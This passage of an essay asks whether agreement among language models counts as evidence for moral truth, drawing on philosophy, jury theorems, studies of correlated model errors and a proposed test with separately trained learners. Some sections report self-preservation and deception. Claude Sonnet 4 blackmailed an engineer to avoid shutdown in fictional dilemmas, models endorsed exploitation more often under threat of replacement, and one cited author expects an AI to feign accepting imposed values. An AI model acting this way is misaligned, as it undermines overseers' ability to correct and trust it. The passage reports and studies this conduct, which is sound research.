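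He gives "how things are" some content by describing an "absolute conception" of the world, a picture that any competent investigators could reach, even if they were very different from humans. People know that grass is green, but creatures with other eyes might have no concept of green, so greenness isn't part of the absolute conception. The physics and biology behind colour vision could be part of it, and they explain why grass looks green to us. Learning this explanation doesn't give people a reason to stop trusting their eyes, because it shows how colour vision helps them find their way around the physical world.

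Explanations of ethical beliefs don't reassure people in the same way. A social scientist might show that a community's ethical concepts help its members find their way around their society. But people can live in many different societies, and someone who has begun to doubt her community's values wants to know whether its way of life is good compared with others. The social scientist's explanation doesn't answer that question, which is itself an ethical one.

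Today's language models are poor candidates for the very different investigators Williams has in mind, because they learned their ethical concepts from human writing. If beings with another origin studied ethics and reached the same conclusions as humans, the agreement would be hard to dismiss as a human peculiarity.

Williams makes an exception for "thick" ethical concepts such as cowardice, brutality and gratitude, which both describe an act and give people a reason to do or avoid it. People who use the concept of brutality can usually agree on whether a farmer's treatment of a hen was brutal, and what he did explains their agreement. The exception doesn't extend to general concepts like "right", whose use the facts don't control in this way. This may be why Misak's claim that the facts explain her moral belief was more convincing for "cruel" than for "reprehensible".

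David Wiggins thought that agreement could count even if no moral fact caused it. People agree that 7 + 5 = 12, and nobody supposes that the sum acts on their brains. They agree partly because anyone who understands the calculation finds that there is "nothing else to think". Wiggins said the same about slavery. Once a person understands what slavery is and takes all the considerations into account, every way of avoiding the conclusion that it is unjust fails. This kind of explanation supports the belief because it consists of the reasons for holding it.

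Using Wiggins's test requires showing what is wrong with the alternatives, not just that people have stopped believing them. If someone knows all about caged hens and thinks their pain counts for very little, that view remains an alternative unless a critic can find the flaw in it. Williams doubts that the comparison with mathematics helps. Any consistent piece of mathematics belongs to mathematics, even if it is trivial or useless, but two consistent bodies of ethical thought can contradict each other, so consistency alone rules out much less in ethics.

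In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Crispin Wright said that a subject has "cognitive command" if we can know in advance that any disagreement about it, apart from those due to vagueness, involves a shortcoming on someone's part, such as missing information, bad working conditions or prejudice. If two people read different temperatures off the same thermometer at the same moment, at least one has made a mistake, but if they disagree about whether a joke is funny, perhaps neither has. When a subject lacks cognitive command, agreement is also weaker evidence of truth, because people who all laugh at a joke may just have the same sense of humour. Ten models could likewise all condemn the cages because they have acquired the same taste.

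### When agreement is supposed to make the claim true

On the constitutive view, there is no independent truth for the judges to detect, but it still matters why they agree, because the definition counts only agreement among judges who meet the ideal conditions and follow the right procedure. Suppose a theory requires each judge to weigh the arguments. If ten judges all repeat a verdict from the same pamphlet, none of them has followed the procedure. A common cause of agreement can therefore show that the ideal conditions were never met.

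Judges who share a background can still weigh arguments carefully, and on some theories that background is what entitles them to be judges. Lewis has no objection to agreement that rests on shared human dispositions, whereas Smith regards such agreement as an accident. A constitutive theorist therefore has to say which shared influences are part of the ideal conditions and which prevent the judges from meeting them.

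Current models are also not ideal judges on any of these theories, so even someone who holds the constitutive view can only use the models' answers as evidence of what ideal judges would accept. The mathematics of evidence therefore applies to both views. The results in *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) don't cover theories on which the opinions being counted determine what is correct. Ideal agreement theories can meet this restriction, provided that the ideal judges are not the judges whose answers we are counting.

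### Ten answers, or one answer ten times

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved the first "jury theorem". Suppose each member of a group has the same better-than-even chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and is right or wrong independently of the others. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty.

Unanimous agreement among independent judges is extremely strong evidence. Let each of ten judges be 70% reliable, meaning that they have a 70% chance of accepting *p* if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Then

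> P(all ten accept *p* | *p* is true) = 0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.0282
>
> P(all ten accept *p* | *p* is false) = 0.3<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.0000059

The first number divided by the second is (0.7/0.3)<sup>10</sup>, so the agreement favours *p* by about 4,784 to 1. Someone who started out undecided should now be more than 99.9% sure of *p*.

In a modified version of the example, there is a 10% chance that all ten judges copied a single source, which is itself 70% reliable. If they did, they all accept *p* whenever the source does.

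> P(all ten accept *p* | *p* is true) = 0.9 × 0.0282 + 0.1 × 0.7 ≈ 0.0954
>
> P(all ten accept *p* | *p* is false) = 0.9 × 0.0000059 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0300

The ratio falls to about 3.2 to 1. The undecided person should now be only 76% sure, compared with 70% after hearing from one judge. The drop is so large because ten independent judges of this quality would hardly ever all be wrong together, so if *p* is false, copying is almost the only way they could all have accepted it. Even a tiny chance of copying does a lot of damage:

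| Chance that all ten copied one source | Support for *p* when all ten accept it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,784 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 95 to 1 |
| 1% | 12 to 1 |
| 10% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 100% | 2.3 to 1 |

More judges wouldn't help. With a 10% chance of copying, a hundred unanimous judges support *p* by only about 2.3 to 1, which is less than ten do, because a hundred independent judges would almost never be unanimous. A single dissenter would help a great deal. If nine judges accept *p* and one rejects it, they can't all have copied the same source, and the support rises to (0.7/0.3)<sup>8</sup>, or about 879 to 1. (This assumes that either everyone copied or nobody did. In practice, nine might have copied while the tenth did not.)

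The same cause can influence judges who don't copy each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who think better of a defendant when it is sunny. Even if the jurors never speak to each other, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the sun is out, and therefore that the others will acquit too. A secret ballot doesn't remove this dependence. Asking ten models a moral question separately doesn't remove it either, since they may have learned from the same text.

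A common cause of agreement can also be good evidence. If ten models condemn the cages because they learned from the same accurate study of injuries in hens, they may well be right. But their agreement then provides about as much evidence as the study alone, and an eleventh model that learned from it would add very little.

If we take the training text as given, the mistakes each model adds to it may be close to independent. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that this creates a problem for the theorem's other assumption, that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, because judges are more likely to be wrong on questions where their shared evidence is misleading. If each model has a 40% chance of being right about such a question, a majority of 11 models will be right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 models about 2% of the time.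 If the models had learned about slavery mainly from slaveholders' letters, adding more models would make the majority more likely to be wrong.

### Mistakes that models share

Nobody knows how reliable models are on moral questions, or how often their training text misleads them. But researchers can measure how often models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They looked at cases where two models were both wrong, because accurate models often agree just by getting the right answer.

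On one leaderboard, Helm, each question had three wrong options, so two mistaken models that chose at random would pick the same one a third of the time. When two of the 71 models there were both wrong, they picked the same option about 60% of the time on average. On the other leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, most questions had nine wrong options, and chance agreement was about 13%. Pairs of the 349 models there agreed on 42% of the questions that both got wrong.

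Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more mistakes. But more accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues don't test why, though they mention research suggesting that different networks come to represent information in similar ways. A less worrying explanation is that better models may rule out the obviously wrong answers and then choose the same tempting wrong one. Another is that some of the official answers may be mistaken, so two good models could both be right but be counted as wrong on the leaderboard.

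Ethics has no answer key for telling these explanations apart, and using another model's answers as the key doesn't solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues graded models this way, the method counted shared mistakes as correct, so it overrated models that were less accurate than the one supplying the answers. Yes-or-no moral questions make the problem worse, because if two models are both wrong about whether caging hens is permissible, they must have given the same answer.

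Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured whether language models make similar forecasting errors. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a yes on each of 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error is its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs, averaging 0.77. They were about as high when Spiro left out questions whose outcomes the models seemed to have learned in training.

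A standard formula turns such correlations into an equivalent number of independent forecasters. If *n* forecasters have errors with the same variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, then the variance of their average error is

> σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

For *m* independent forecasters it would be σ²/*m*. The two are equal when

> *m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With *n* = 3 and ρ = 0.77, *m* is 3/2.54, or about 1.2. So averaging the three models' forecasts reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts would. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise *m* above 1/0.77, or about 1.3.

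Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, three people would be worth about 2.1 independent forecasters, and a large crowd would be worth almost five. These figures come from a different study, so the comparison is rough. The measure also exaggerates how much bias the models share. If everyone gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads and it does, they all make the same error, though none of them is biased. Some of the correlation among the models must come from such surprises. But the models did share a bias, because all three tended to overestimate how often the answer would be yes.

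Spiro's results also suggest that the models learned some of their shared bias from people's writing. He compared the models' errors in five subject areas with those of Metaculus users on questions resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The models tended to overestimate most in the same areas as people had (the correlation was 0.87). Five areas are too few to prove much, but the pattern is consistent with this explanation.

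### Signs of training in moral answers

Even without an answer key for ethics, researchers can look for signs that something other than the facts of a case affects a model's verdict. One sign is that the verdict changes with the language of the question. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One test used dilemmas that native speakers of each language had judged. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with those speakers, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

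On questions of Chinese origin, the models matched the Chinese judges slightly better when answering in Russian than in Chinese, so they had not simply adopted the morals of whichever community spoke the language. Part of the variation probably reflects weaker language skills, since a model that only partly understands a dilemma in Hindi may give an odd verdict for that reason alone. Wright would count this poor understanding as a shortcoming that explains the disagreement without any difference in values.

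The models' reasoning varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had a second model classify the explanations that one of the stronger models gave. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences, was the most common in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties came first. So the same way of thinking can lead to different verdicts. Machidon and colleagues also found similar verdicts with different stated reasons.

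Farid and colleagues also looked for the sources of the moral answers of OLMo 2, whose training data is public, by searching that data for exact phrases from the answers. Only about 3% of the words in its English answers belonged to matching phrases, and these were mostly in the middle of the reasoning rather than in the final verdict, so the model was not reciting. But it could still have absorbed opinions from the data without copying the wording, as people do from their parents, and a search for exact phrases can't detect that.

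The matching texts differed between languages, so Farid and colleagues conclude that similar moral reasoning can emerge from different training evidence. This conclusion is less secure than it looks because the search matches text word for word. An answer in Russian will mostly match Russian text, even if the model learned the underlying idea from English. All the answers also came from one network trained on all of the text.

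*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* instead examines the internal activity of 14 models from four families, two Western and two Chinese. The researchers recorded each network's activity as it processed scenarios about a moral foundation such as care, then subtracted its average activity for other scenarios to get a direction in the network's internal space that represents care. Models that had only been through pretraining already separated the moral foundations in roughly the way people do, and post-training changed the pattern selectively. Pushing a network's activity along one of these directions also changed its moral answers predictably. At least some of the similarity between models therefore arises before their developers reward any behavior, which fits Mazeika and colleagues' suspicion about overlapping pretraining data.

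Another sign of training is that a model's answers make cultures look more alike than they are. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini questions from international surveys, such as whether divorce or taking a bribe can ever be justified. They asked the questions in the languages used for each country's survey and compared the model's answers with those of people living there. The gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller in the model's answers than in people's. The model condemned bribery and tax fraud almost equally in every language, and its answers about matters such as divorce and euthanasia stayed close to the Western range. On political violence, however, its answers varied more between countries than people's did.

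A realist might welcome some of this flattening. If bribery is wrong, a good judge should say so in every language. But Western countries produced a large share of the training text, which could instead explain the answers about divorce and euthanasia. Huemer and Cofnas have much the same dispute over liberal values. Huemer could say that the model has learned the values that reflection favours, and Cofnas could reply that it has learned those of the societies that produce the most text.

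A lack of variation can also come from missing information. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found that small, older models such as GPT-2 showed far less moral variation between countries than surveys do. These models also tended to treat as acceptable many acts that most survey respondents rejected. They probably had too little information about the countries to distinguish them, so their uniformity is poor evidence of moral insight.

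### How far trained values carry over

Researchers may not be able to get around post-training by asking models about unfamiliar cases, because research at Anthropic suggests that developers can teach models more than particular answers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI can protect itself or its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing the engineer about to shut it down. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing an average of 22% of the time.

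The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

They then tried conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the model gives careful advice. These worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text, although they were much less like the test. The model trained on them also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

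If ten models agree about a case that none of them met in post-training, the reason may still be that their developers taught them similar general values, which they then applied to the new case. Agreement on reasons doesn't rule this out, since the most effective training taught the model to give reasons. A good upbringing also teaches reasons, and a person who learned good reasons from her parents can still be right. But if ten people learned the same reasons from the same teacher, their agreement mostly shows that she taught them effectively.

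Kutasov and colleagues think that when post-training doesn't cover a situation, a model tends to fall back on what it learned in pretraining, including how AIs behave in science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though an ideal observer's verdict shouldn't depend on its name. If the researchers' explanation is right, models may agree in familiar situations because their developers rewarded similar answers, and in unfamiliar ones because they learned from similar text. The experiments involved only Anthropic's models and mostly a few kinds of misconduct, so other developers' training may carry over to new situations better or worse.

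### People share causes too

Human agreement also has common causes. All people descend from the same distant ancestors, and most learn their first moral views from their parents. If common causes weaken the evidence from agreement among models, they should also weaken the evidence from agreement among people.

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) develops this worry about evolution. People nearly everywhere think that they should look after their own children before strangers and return favours. Natural selection can explain why, since ancestors with such tendencies left more descendants. It shaped people's considered judgments indirectly, through basic inclinations like a chimpanzee's readiness to help another that has groomed it. Male lions often kill cubs that aren't theirs, and the mothers mate with them soon afterwards. Street thinks that if humans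 had evolved to live like that, their considered moral judgments would have been very different.

Realists have to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the moral truths they believe in. If there is no relation, she argues, people are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. They might arrive, but only by luck. Reflection can't correct the course, because people can test their values only against other values they hold, and evolution has influenced those too.

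Realists could say instead that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street replies that there is a simpler explanation. Returning favours leads to further cooperation, which helps people survive whether or not they ought to return them, so the supposed moral truth adds nothing to the explanation.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already had, whether or not pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If they are, evolution could have given people roughly correct values without their ancestors detecting any moral truth, because it made them enjoy much of what helped them survive and then value what they enjoyed. If they are not, many of our values are mistaken, and realists should accept that. This defence of realism works better for the badness of pain than for more specific views,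 such as how much a stranger's pain matters compared with a daughter's.

Street takes the dilemma as a reason to reject realism and hold that moral truth depends on people's attitudes, rather than concluding that most human values are mistaken. If it does, there is no independent moral truth for evolution to have pushed people away from. Constitutive convergence therefore avoids the dilemma, but its defenders still have to say whether beings who evolved like lions would count among the judges, and if not, why not.

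Language models learned from text written by humans, so any bias that evolution gave to human values probably reached the models too. Their training adds other shared causes of agreement. The shared causes of human and model agreement differ in three ways that affect how much the agreement is worth.

The influences that models share may be more specific than those that people share. Evolution may explain why people care about their children and resent cheats, but it explains little about their views on the size of a hen's cage. People from different families, religions and trades bring different influences to that question, so their agreement is harder to attribute to a shared one. Models may share influences on that particular verdict, because their training text contains arguments about battery cages and raters may have scored their answers to questions about farming.

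People also keep having experiences that can contradict what they were taught, as the farmer did when she spent a night in the hen shed. Evolution may have shaped her reaction, but the people who taught her about hens didn't supply it. By contrast, most of what could correct a model comes from the human writing and the developer that taught it.

The last difference is that, unlike natural selection, developers have opinions about ethics and deliberately train their models towards them. Agreement among models may therefore mainly reflect agreement among their developers. That is some evidence, since developers may have thought carefully and consulted people who know about farming or philosophy. But it comes from perhaps ten companies, whose staff read many of the same books and one another's papers, and releasing another hundred models wouldn't add to it.

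## What a fair test with AI learners would need

We would learn more from agreement among learners who had received very different moral teaching. The test proposed below would use such learners. Nobody has run it, although researchers have built parts of it for other purposes.

### A proposed design

Researchers would train several groups of learners from scratch, each on text from a different moral tradition. One group might learn from Chinese books written before 1840, another from English books written before 1914, and a third from today's web. Each group would contain several learners that differ only in the random numbers used to start training, to show how much learners disagree by chance. Each group would also need its own raters and guidelines in post-training, because shared ones could push the groups toward agreement even though they were pretrained on separate texts.

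All the groups would then study the same non-moral facts. A learner that knows nothing after 1840 doesn't know what a battery cage is, so its first answer about caged hens would reveal little about its values. The researchers would test every learner on the facts before asking it any moral questions. Writing the course neutrally would be difficult, since even the word "crowded" suggests a moral judgment.

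Next, each learner would work alone towards reflective equilibrium. Copies of each learner would take the cases in different orders, because simulated agents with the same starting point often reached different equilibria. The groups would exchange arguments only afterwards, without vote counts, so that no learner could simply join a majority.

The researchers would have to choose carefully what they reward during reflection. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a small model, Gemma-4 4B, that judged its own moral arguments in a tournament and received rewards for the better ones. The training made the model more decisive but more pliable. The paper concludes that training can make a model more consistent without improving the moral judgment that consistency is supposed to indicate.

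The learners would also need a source of correction that the researchers don't control. They could advise people on real decisions, then hear from those who followed the advice and those who were worse off because of it. These reports must be able to change the learners' later verdicts, not just their tone. Each group of learners should hear from different people, since people's reports contain moral opinions as well as facts.

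Finally, the researchers would try to overturn the verdicts. Opponents would write new arguments, and the researchers would retrain each learner slightly towards the opposite view. Suppose a learner that accepts the cages comes to condemn them after 200 training examples, but reversing that change takes 5,000. Condemning the cages is then the more stable view, which is some evidence that it is indefeasible in Misak's sense. The retraining has to be modest because enough of it could probably produce any verdict.

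A view can also resist change for reasons unrelated to its merits. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering pretraining data made models unusually resistant to later tampering meant to restore harmful capabilities. A learner might likewise keep a moral view because its pretraining text left out the alternatives.

*The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (Zgliczyński-Cuber, 2025) suggests further ways to tell a real moral pattern from a statistical accident. A real pattern should carry over from one area to another, such as from medicine to business. It should hold up in borderline cases, predict new moral judgments and be simple. But a consistent prejudice could pass most of these tests. For example, "only humans count" is simple and carries over from farming to medical research.

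### Mathematics and taste as comparisons

The same learners would also answer questions about mathematics and taste. The mathematical answers they agree on should tend to be true, and a proof checker can confirm many of them. Agreement about taste, such as whether tea is better with milk, should come mostly from shared training.

Let W be the average agreement between learners from the same group, B the average agreement between learners from different groups, and k the agreement expected by chance. The share of agreement that carries over from one group to another is

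> (B − k) / (W − k)

Here are some invented figures for yes-or-no questions, with chance agreement at 50%:

| Subject | Same group | Different groups | Share that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90% | 88% | 0.95 |
| Taste | 90% | 54% | 0.10 |
| Morality | 90% | 70% | 0.50 |

If the share for mathematics were low, the learners would probably be too weak for their moral disagreements to mean much. If the share for taste were high, the groups would probably have a hidden influence in common. The taste questions should concern things on which cultures differ, since nearly everyone likes some things, such as ripe fruit. The moral questions would have to be ones reasonable people dispute, since easy ones would inflate the agreement.

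The change in agreement over time would matter more than any single figure. If agreement on moral questions started near the level for taste and rose towards the level for mathematics as the learners reflected and received correction, something other than their original teaching would have brought them together. That might not be moral truth, since a stronger preference for simple theories increased agreement in Freivogel's simulations.

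### What researchers have already built

Several teams have trained models only on old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM from English text published between 1700 and 1913. Because ordinary post-training would bring modern language and attitudes back in, they limited its sample answers to words from an old source passage, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". This does not remove all modern influence, since Claude, a modern model, wrote the questions for the first thousand answers.

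A clean cutoff is hard to achieve. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model trained on 12,262 Chinese books classified as written before 1840. An earlier version dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. It mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty and included his collected works. Even after a thorough repair, Liu found at least four late books and many modern notes. Luo and colleagues point out a similar leak in Talkie, a model meant to know nothing after 1930, which could name who was US president in 1936.

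These models are also weak. TypewriterLM scored 43% on an easy science test, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model. Some of the science is newer than 1913, which may explain part of the gap, but a learner at this level would probably still fail the comparison with mathematics and reason poorly about ethics.

Old text does contain different moral teaching. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918. A small model given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger model given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw wrote a birth notice.

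The closest thing to a moral comparison is *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether talking to Talkie would change people's picture of the past. It found that these conversations weakened the belief that people were more moral a century ago. For this study, the researchers collected verdicts from Talkie and GPT-5.5 on 12 subjects, including contraception, the death penalty and married women's paid work, and the two models gave opposite verdicts on ten.

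The researchers chose contested subjects, so the figure doesn't measure how often the two models disagree in general. GPT-5.5 also often declined to take a side until the researchers restricted its options, and Talkie's answers were split on euthanasia and on hitting children. Still, the result makes it less likely that every language model ends up with the same morals whatever text it is trained on.

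The learners need the same facts because their moral disagreements may rest partly on factual ones. Talkie called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful", because differences of race are "hostile to harmony in marriage". That is partly a prediction about how such marriages turn out, which evidence could correct. Nobody has given Talkie and GPT-5.5 the same evidence and time to reflect, and then checked whether they still disagree.

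Another approach is to filter modern text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested removing discussion of AI from pretraining data. The difference between models trained on filtered and unfiltered data largely disappeared after post-training. If moral filtering works the same way, separate pretraining followed by shared post-training would not be enough for a fair test.

### Too much moral text or too little

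Even text from different centuries and countries comes from humans, who share an evolutionary history and often a religion. Polish and English writers, for example, both drew on the Bible. The main obstacle to a fair test is that researchers could remove this shared teaching entirely only by removing moral text, which might leave the learner with no moral concepts.

A similar problem arises for tests of consciousness. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers discusses a proposal by Susan Schneider and Ed Turner to look for AI systems that describe features of consciousness compellingly. Such descriptions count as evidence only if nobody trained the system on those features, and Chalmers asks whether anyone could build a language model that meets this condition.

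Leaving out post-training does not solve the problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) studied four models that had only been pretrained. For each model, a program labeled moral statements true or false, searching for the set of labels that was most consistent and that let the model best predict each label from the others. These labels matched people's everyday moral judgments at least 81% of the time, although the program never used those judgments. The models had evidently absorbed much of ordinary morality from text, and the search for coherence brought it out. Reflection could also bring out this absorbed morality, and researchers might mistake it for a discovery.

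A learner might build moral concepts out of other norms. Liga and Yu (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, examined attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between words. In all 14 models, the heads that changed moral answers were just as important for other judgments about whether conduct meets a standard. A learner trained only on text about chess blunders and bad grammar might therefore acquire some general idea of breaking a norm. But Liga and Yu's models had all been trained on moral text, so the results don't show that this idea would develop into a moral one. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also suggests that models relate moral concerns to one another in ways that reflect the statistics of their training text.

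Filtering out moral text would be crude, because most writing about people contains moral words, and a learner without that writing would know little about people. One compromise is to keep moral text in general but remove everything about a single subject, such as the treatment of animals. We could then see whether the learners reach the same view of caged hens without having read anyone else's. But they would still start from the same general principles, so the test would mostly show how they apply those principles.

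### When learners mean different things

Suppose one learner calls caging hens wrong and another denies it. They may disagree about caging hens, or they may mean different things by "wrong". In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons invented a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth about this problem.

They adapted it from Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. People there use "water" to mean their own liquid, so they don't contradict a visitor who says that water on Earth is H<sub>2</sub>O. Some realists, notably Richard Boyd, think moral words get their meaning in a similar way, from whatever property regulates people's use of them. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a blog essay, gives the example of a society whose members praise acts for maximising happiness. On this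 view, their word "right" would refer to maximising happiness.

People on another planet might also use "right" to guide and praise conduct, but with a different property regulating their use of it, such as keeping to certain duties. On Boyd's account, the word would refer to different things on the two planets, so both sides could be correct. Horgan and Timmons think this is the wrong result. If the two peoples argued about whether to break a promise, they would seem to disagree about what to do, unlike the people who talk about different liquids.

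According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think that any version of realism the Moral Twin Earth objection applies to is hopeless. Others doubt that the intuitions behind the objection are reliable. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend these intuitions against Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to explain them away.

The thought experiment suggests looking at what an AI learner does with a word as well as what it applies the word to. A learner probably means what we mean by "wrong" if judging an act wrong leads it to advise against the act, criticise people who do it, and expect reasons from anyone who disagrees. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a machine that wants only to win at Go. The machine might take "killing all humans has negative utility" as a claim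 about its chances of winning, in which case it could deny the claim without disagreeing with us about morality.

Lu expects that as AI systems grow more capable, it will become important to ask how their moral judgments differ in meaning from human ones. In a test of convergence, this question matters from the start, because if two learners mean different things, neither agreement nor disagreement in their verdicts is evidence about whether they converge. The researchers should decide how to check for shared meaning before they see any verdicts. Otherwise, they could dismiss every learner that disagrees as having a different concept.

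### Who chooses the data and the rewards

Choosing what a learner reads is a moral choice. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compares methods for removing harmful text from pretraining data. Each method targets a particular kind of harm and so affects some groups more than others, and filters based on rules or classifiers consistently worsened the underrepresentation of women. *Wieszcz-XIX* argues against suppressing antisemitic output from its models, because that would make them less useful for studying history.

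Whoever designs a test of convergence has to decide whether racist newspapers belong to a moral tradition or are just a source of error, and whether a description of a hen's pain belongs in the course on non-moral facts. Choosing what to reward raises the same problem. Rewarding simple principles favours some moral theories over others, and rewarding agreement would make the result worthless.

Researchers can't avoid such choices, but they can reduce the effect of any one person's values. Teams with opposing moral views, including people who defend factory farming and people who want to abolish it, could each build a version of the test and announce their choices in advance. If all the versions gave the same result, that result would be harder to attribute to one team's values.

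### A fictional case on another planet

An independent researcher ran small experiments, posted on the online forum LessWrong, that used existing models and so took fewer resources than training new learners. The researcher gave the models a case with no ordinary incentive to behave morally. Each model played a company director whose job was to make a profit. The Veth, creatures on a distant planet, form bonds that last for years and show distress when those bonds are disrupted. Capturing them for unpaid labour would cut costs by 40% and triple output, with no legal risk or damage to reputation. The researcher also told the models to set aside any ethical views they already had.

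The post reports that 97 of 100 trials went against the practice, but its detailed results do not add up to that number. One of the five models refused to take part in any of its 20 trials. In the other 80, the researcher counted 51 answers that rejected the plan and treated the creatures' interests as a reason. Another 22 rejected it mainly on practical grounds, such as the risk of resistance. The remaining seven either approved the plan or reached no clear verdict against it. That last group grew to 13 when the researcher told the models they would be shut down and replaced unless they recommended the plan.

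Most of the models' verdicts went against the practice, but this can't settle whether reasoning alone leads to moral conclusions. The Veth are fictional, but the models' training data covered slavery and probably included many stories about mistreated aliens. Telling a model to ignore its ethical views does not remove what it learned in training. The questions also steered the models, which were asked what follows from overriding the creatures' interests before they were asked for a verdict.

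The researcher acknowledges the influence of post-training and suggests repeating the experiment with models that have not been through it. Alizadeh and colleagues' results show that those models would also start with ordinary morality.

In one trial, the smallest model gave a dissenting answer. It recognised that the Veth had preferences and social bonds, but recommended exploiting their problem-solving abilities for the company. Noticing that a creature has interests does not by itself give a learner a reason to respect those interests.

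### Agreement from the need to cooperate

Learners taught separately might also agree because they face the same problems. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares this to sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar bodies independently because both live in water. She argues that any social species is likely to adopt a rule against killing members of its own group, since groups without one tend to die out. AI agents that depend on one another could similarly arrive at norms like ours, even if there are no independent moral truths.

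Sekatskaya thinks such norms would be "robust enough to be accepted as true" by rational agents who must cooperate to survive. But a norm can be useful to everyone who accepts it and still be wrong. Companies that secretly fix prices have to keep their promises to one another, and price-fixers in different countries may independently settle on the same rules. Their agreement shows that the rules work for them, but not that the rules are fair to their customers.

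The rule in her example also protects only members of the group. Hens can't retaliate or refuse to trade, so the need to cooperate gives nobody a reason to let them out of their cages. Learners that cooperated well with one another and with farmers might all accept the cages. Someone who holds the constitutive view could make the need to cooperate one of the ideal conditions, but that would leave the hens out, just as self-interested bargaining does. Misak would ask whether the norm survives the experience of those it leaves out. Smith's ideal agents want all agents to be able to satisfy their desires, including those with nothing to offer in return.

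But a value that began as an aid to cooperation can outlast its usefulness. Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people caring about babies. Evolution may have made people care because the species would otherwise have died out, but most would refuse the pill even for a reward, because they now care for the babies' own sake. She thinks an AI could keep its moral values in the same way if it identified with them and people respected its rights. If people tried to force the values on it, she expects it would pretend to accept them.

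The proposed test could check this explanation by varying how much the learners need one another. Some learners would have to work with equals, some would work alone, and some would have power over weaker parties. If only those working with equals came to condemn exploitation, the need to cooperate would probably explain their agreement. That explanation would be much less convincing if learners in all three conditions condemned mistreating a creature that could neither help nor harm them.

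### What each result would mean

The learners' verdicts, like those of current models, could only be evidence of what ideal judges would accept. The table assumes that the learners agreed about mathematics, kept disagreeing about taste and used moral words in the same way. Smith's column refers to his 1994 theory unless it mentions the newer one.

| Result | Firth | Misak | Smith | A realist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
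| **Agreement** on nearly all moral questions | Ideal observers may react alike too, if the learners predict human reactions well. | The shared beliefs look more likely to survive further inquiry, unless something like the need to cooperate explains them better. | This is weak support, because one possible rational dissenter would still refute the theory. | The shared claims gain support, and the more independent the learners were, the more they gain. |
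| **Partial agreement**, for instance on torture but not on caged hens | Torture may be wrong while caging hens is neither right nor wrong. | Inquiry should go on about the hens, though the question may have no answer. | There may be no moral fact about the hens. The newer theory allows for this, since ideal agents need to share only two desires. | The claim about torture gains support. The truth about the hens may just be harder to find. |
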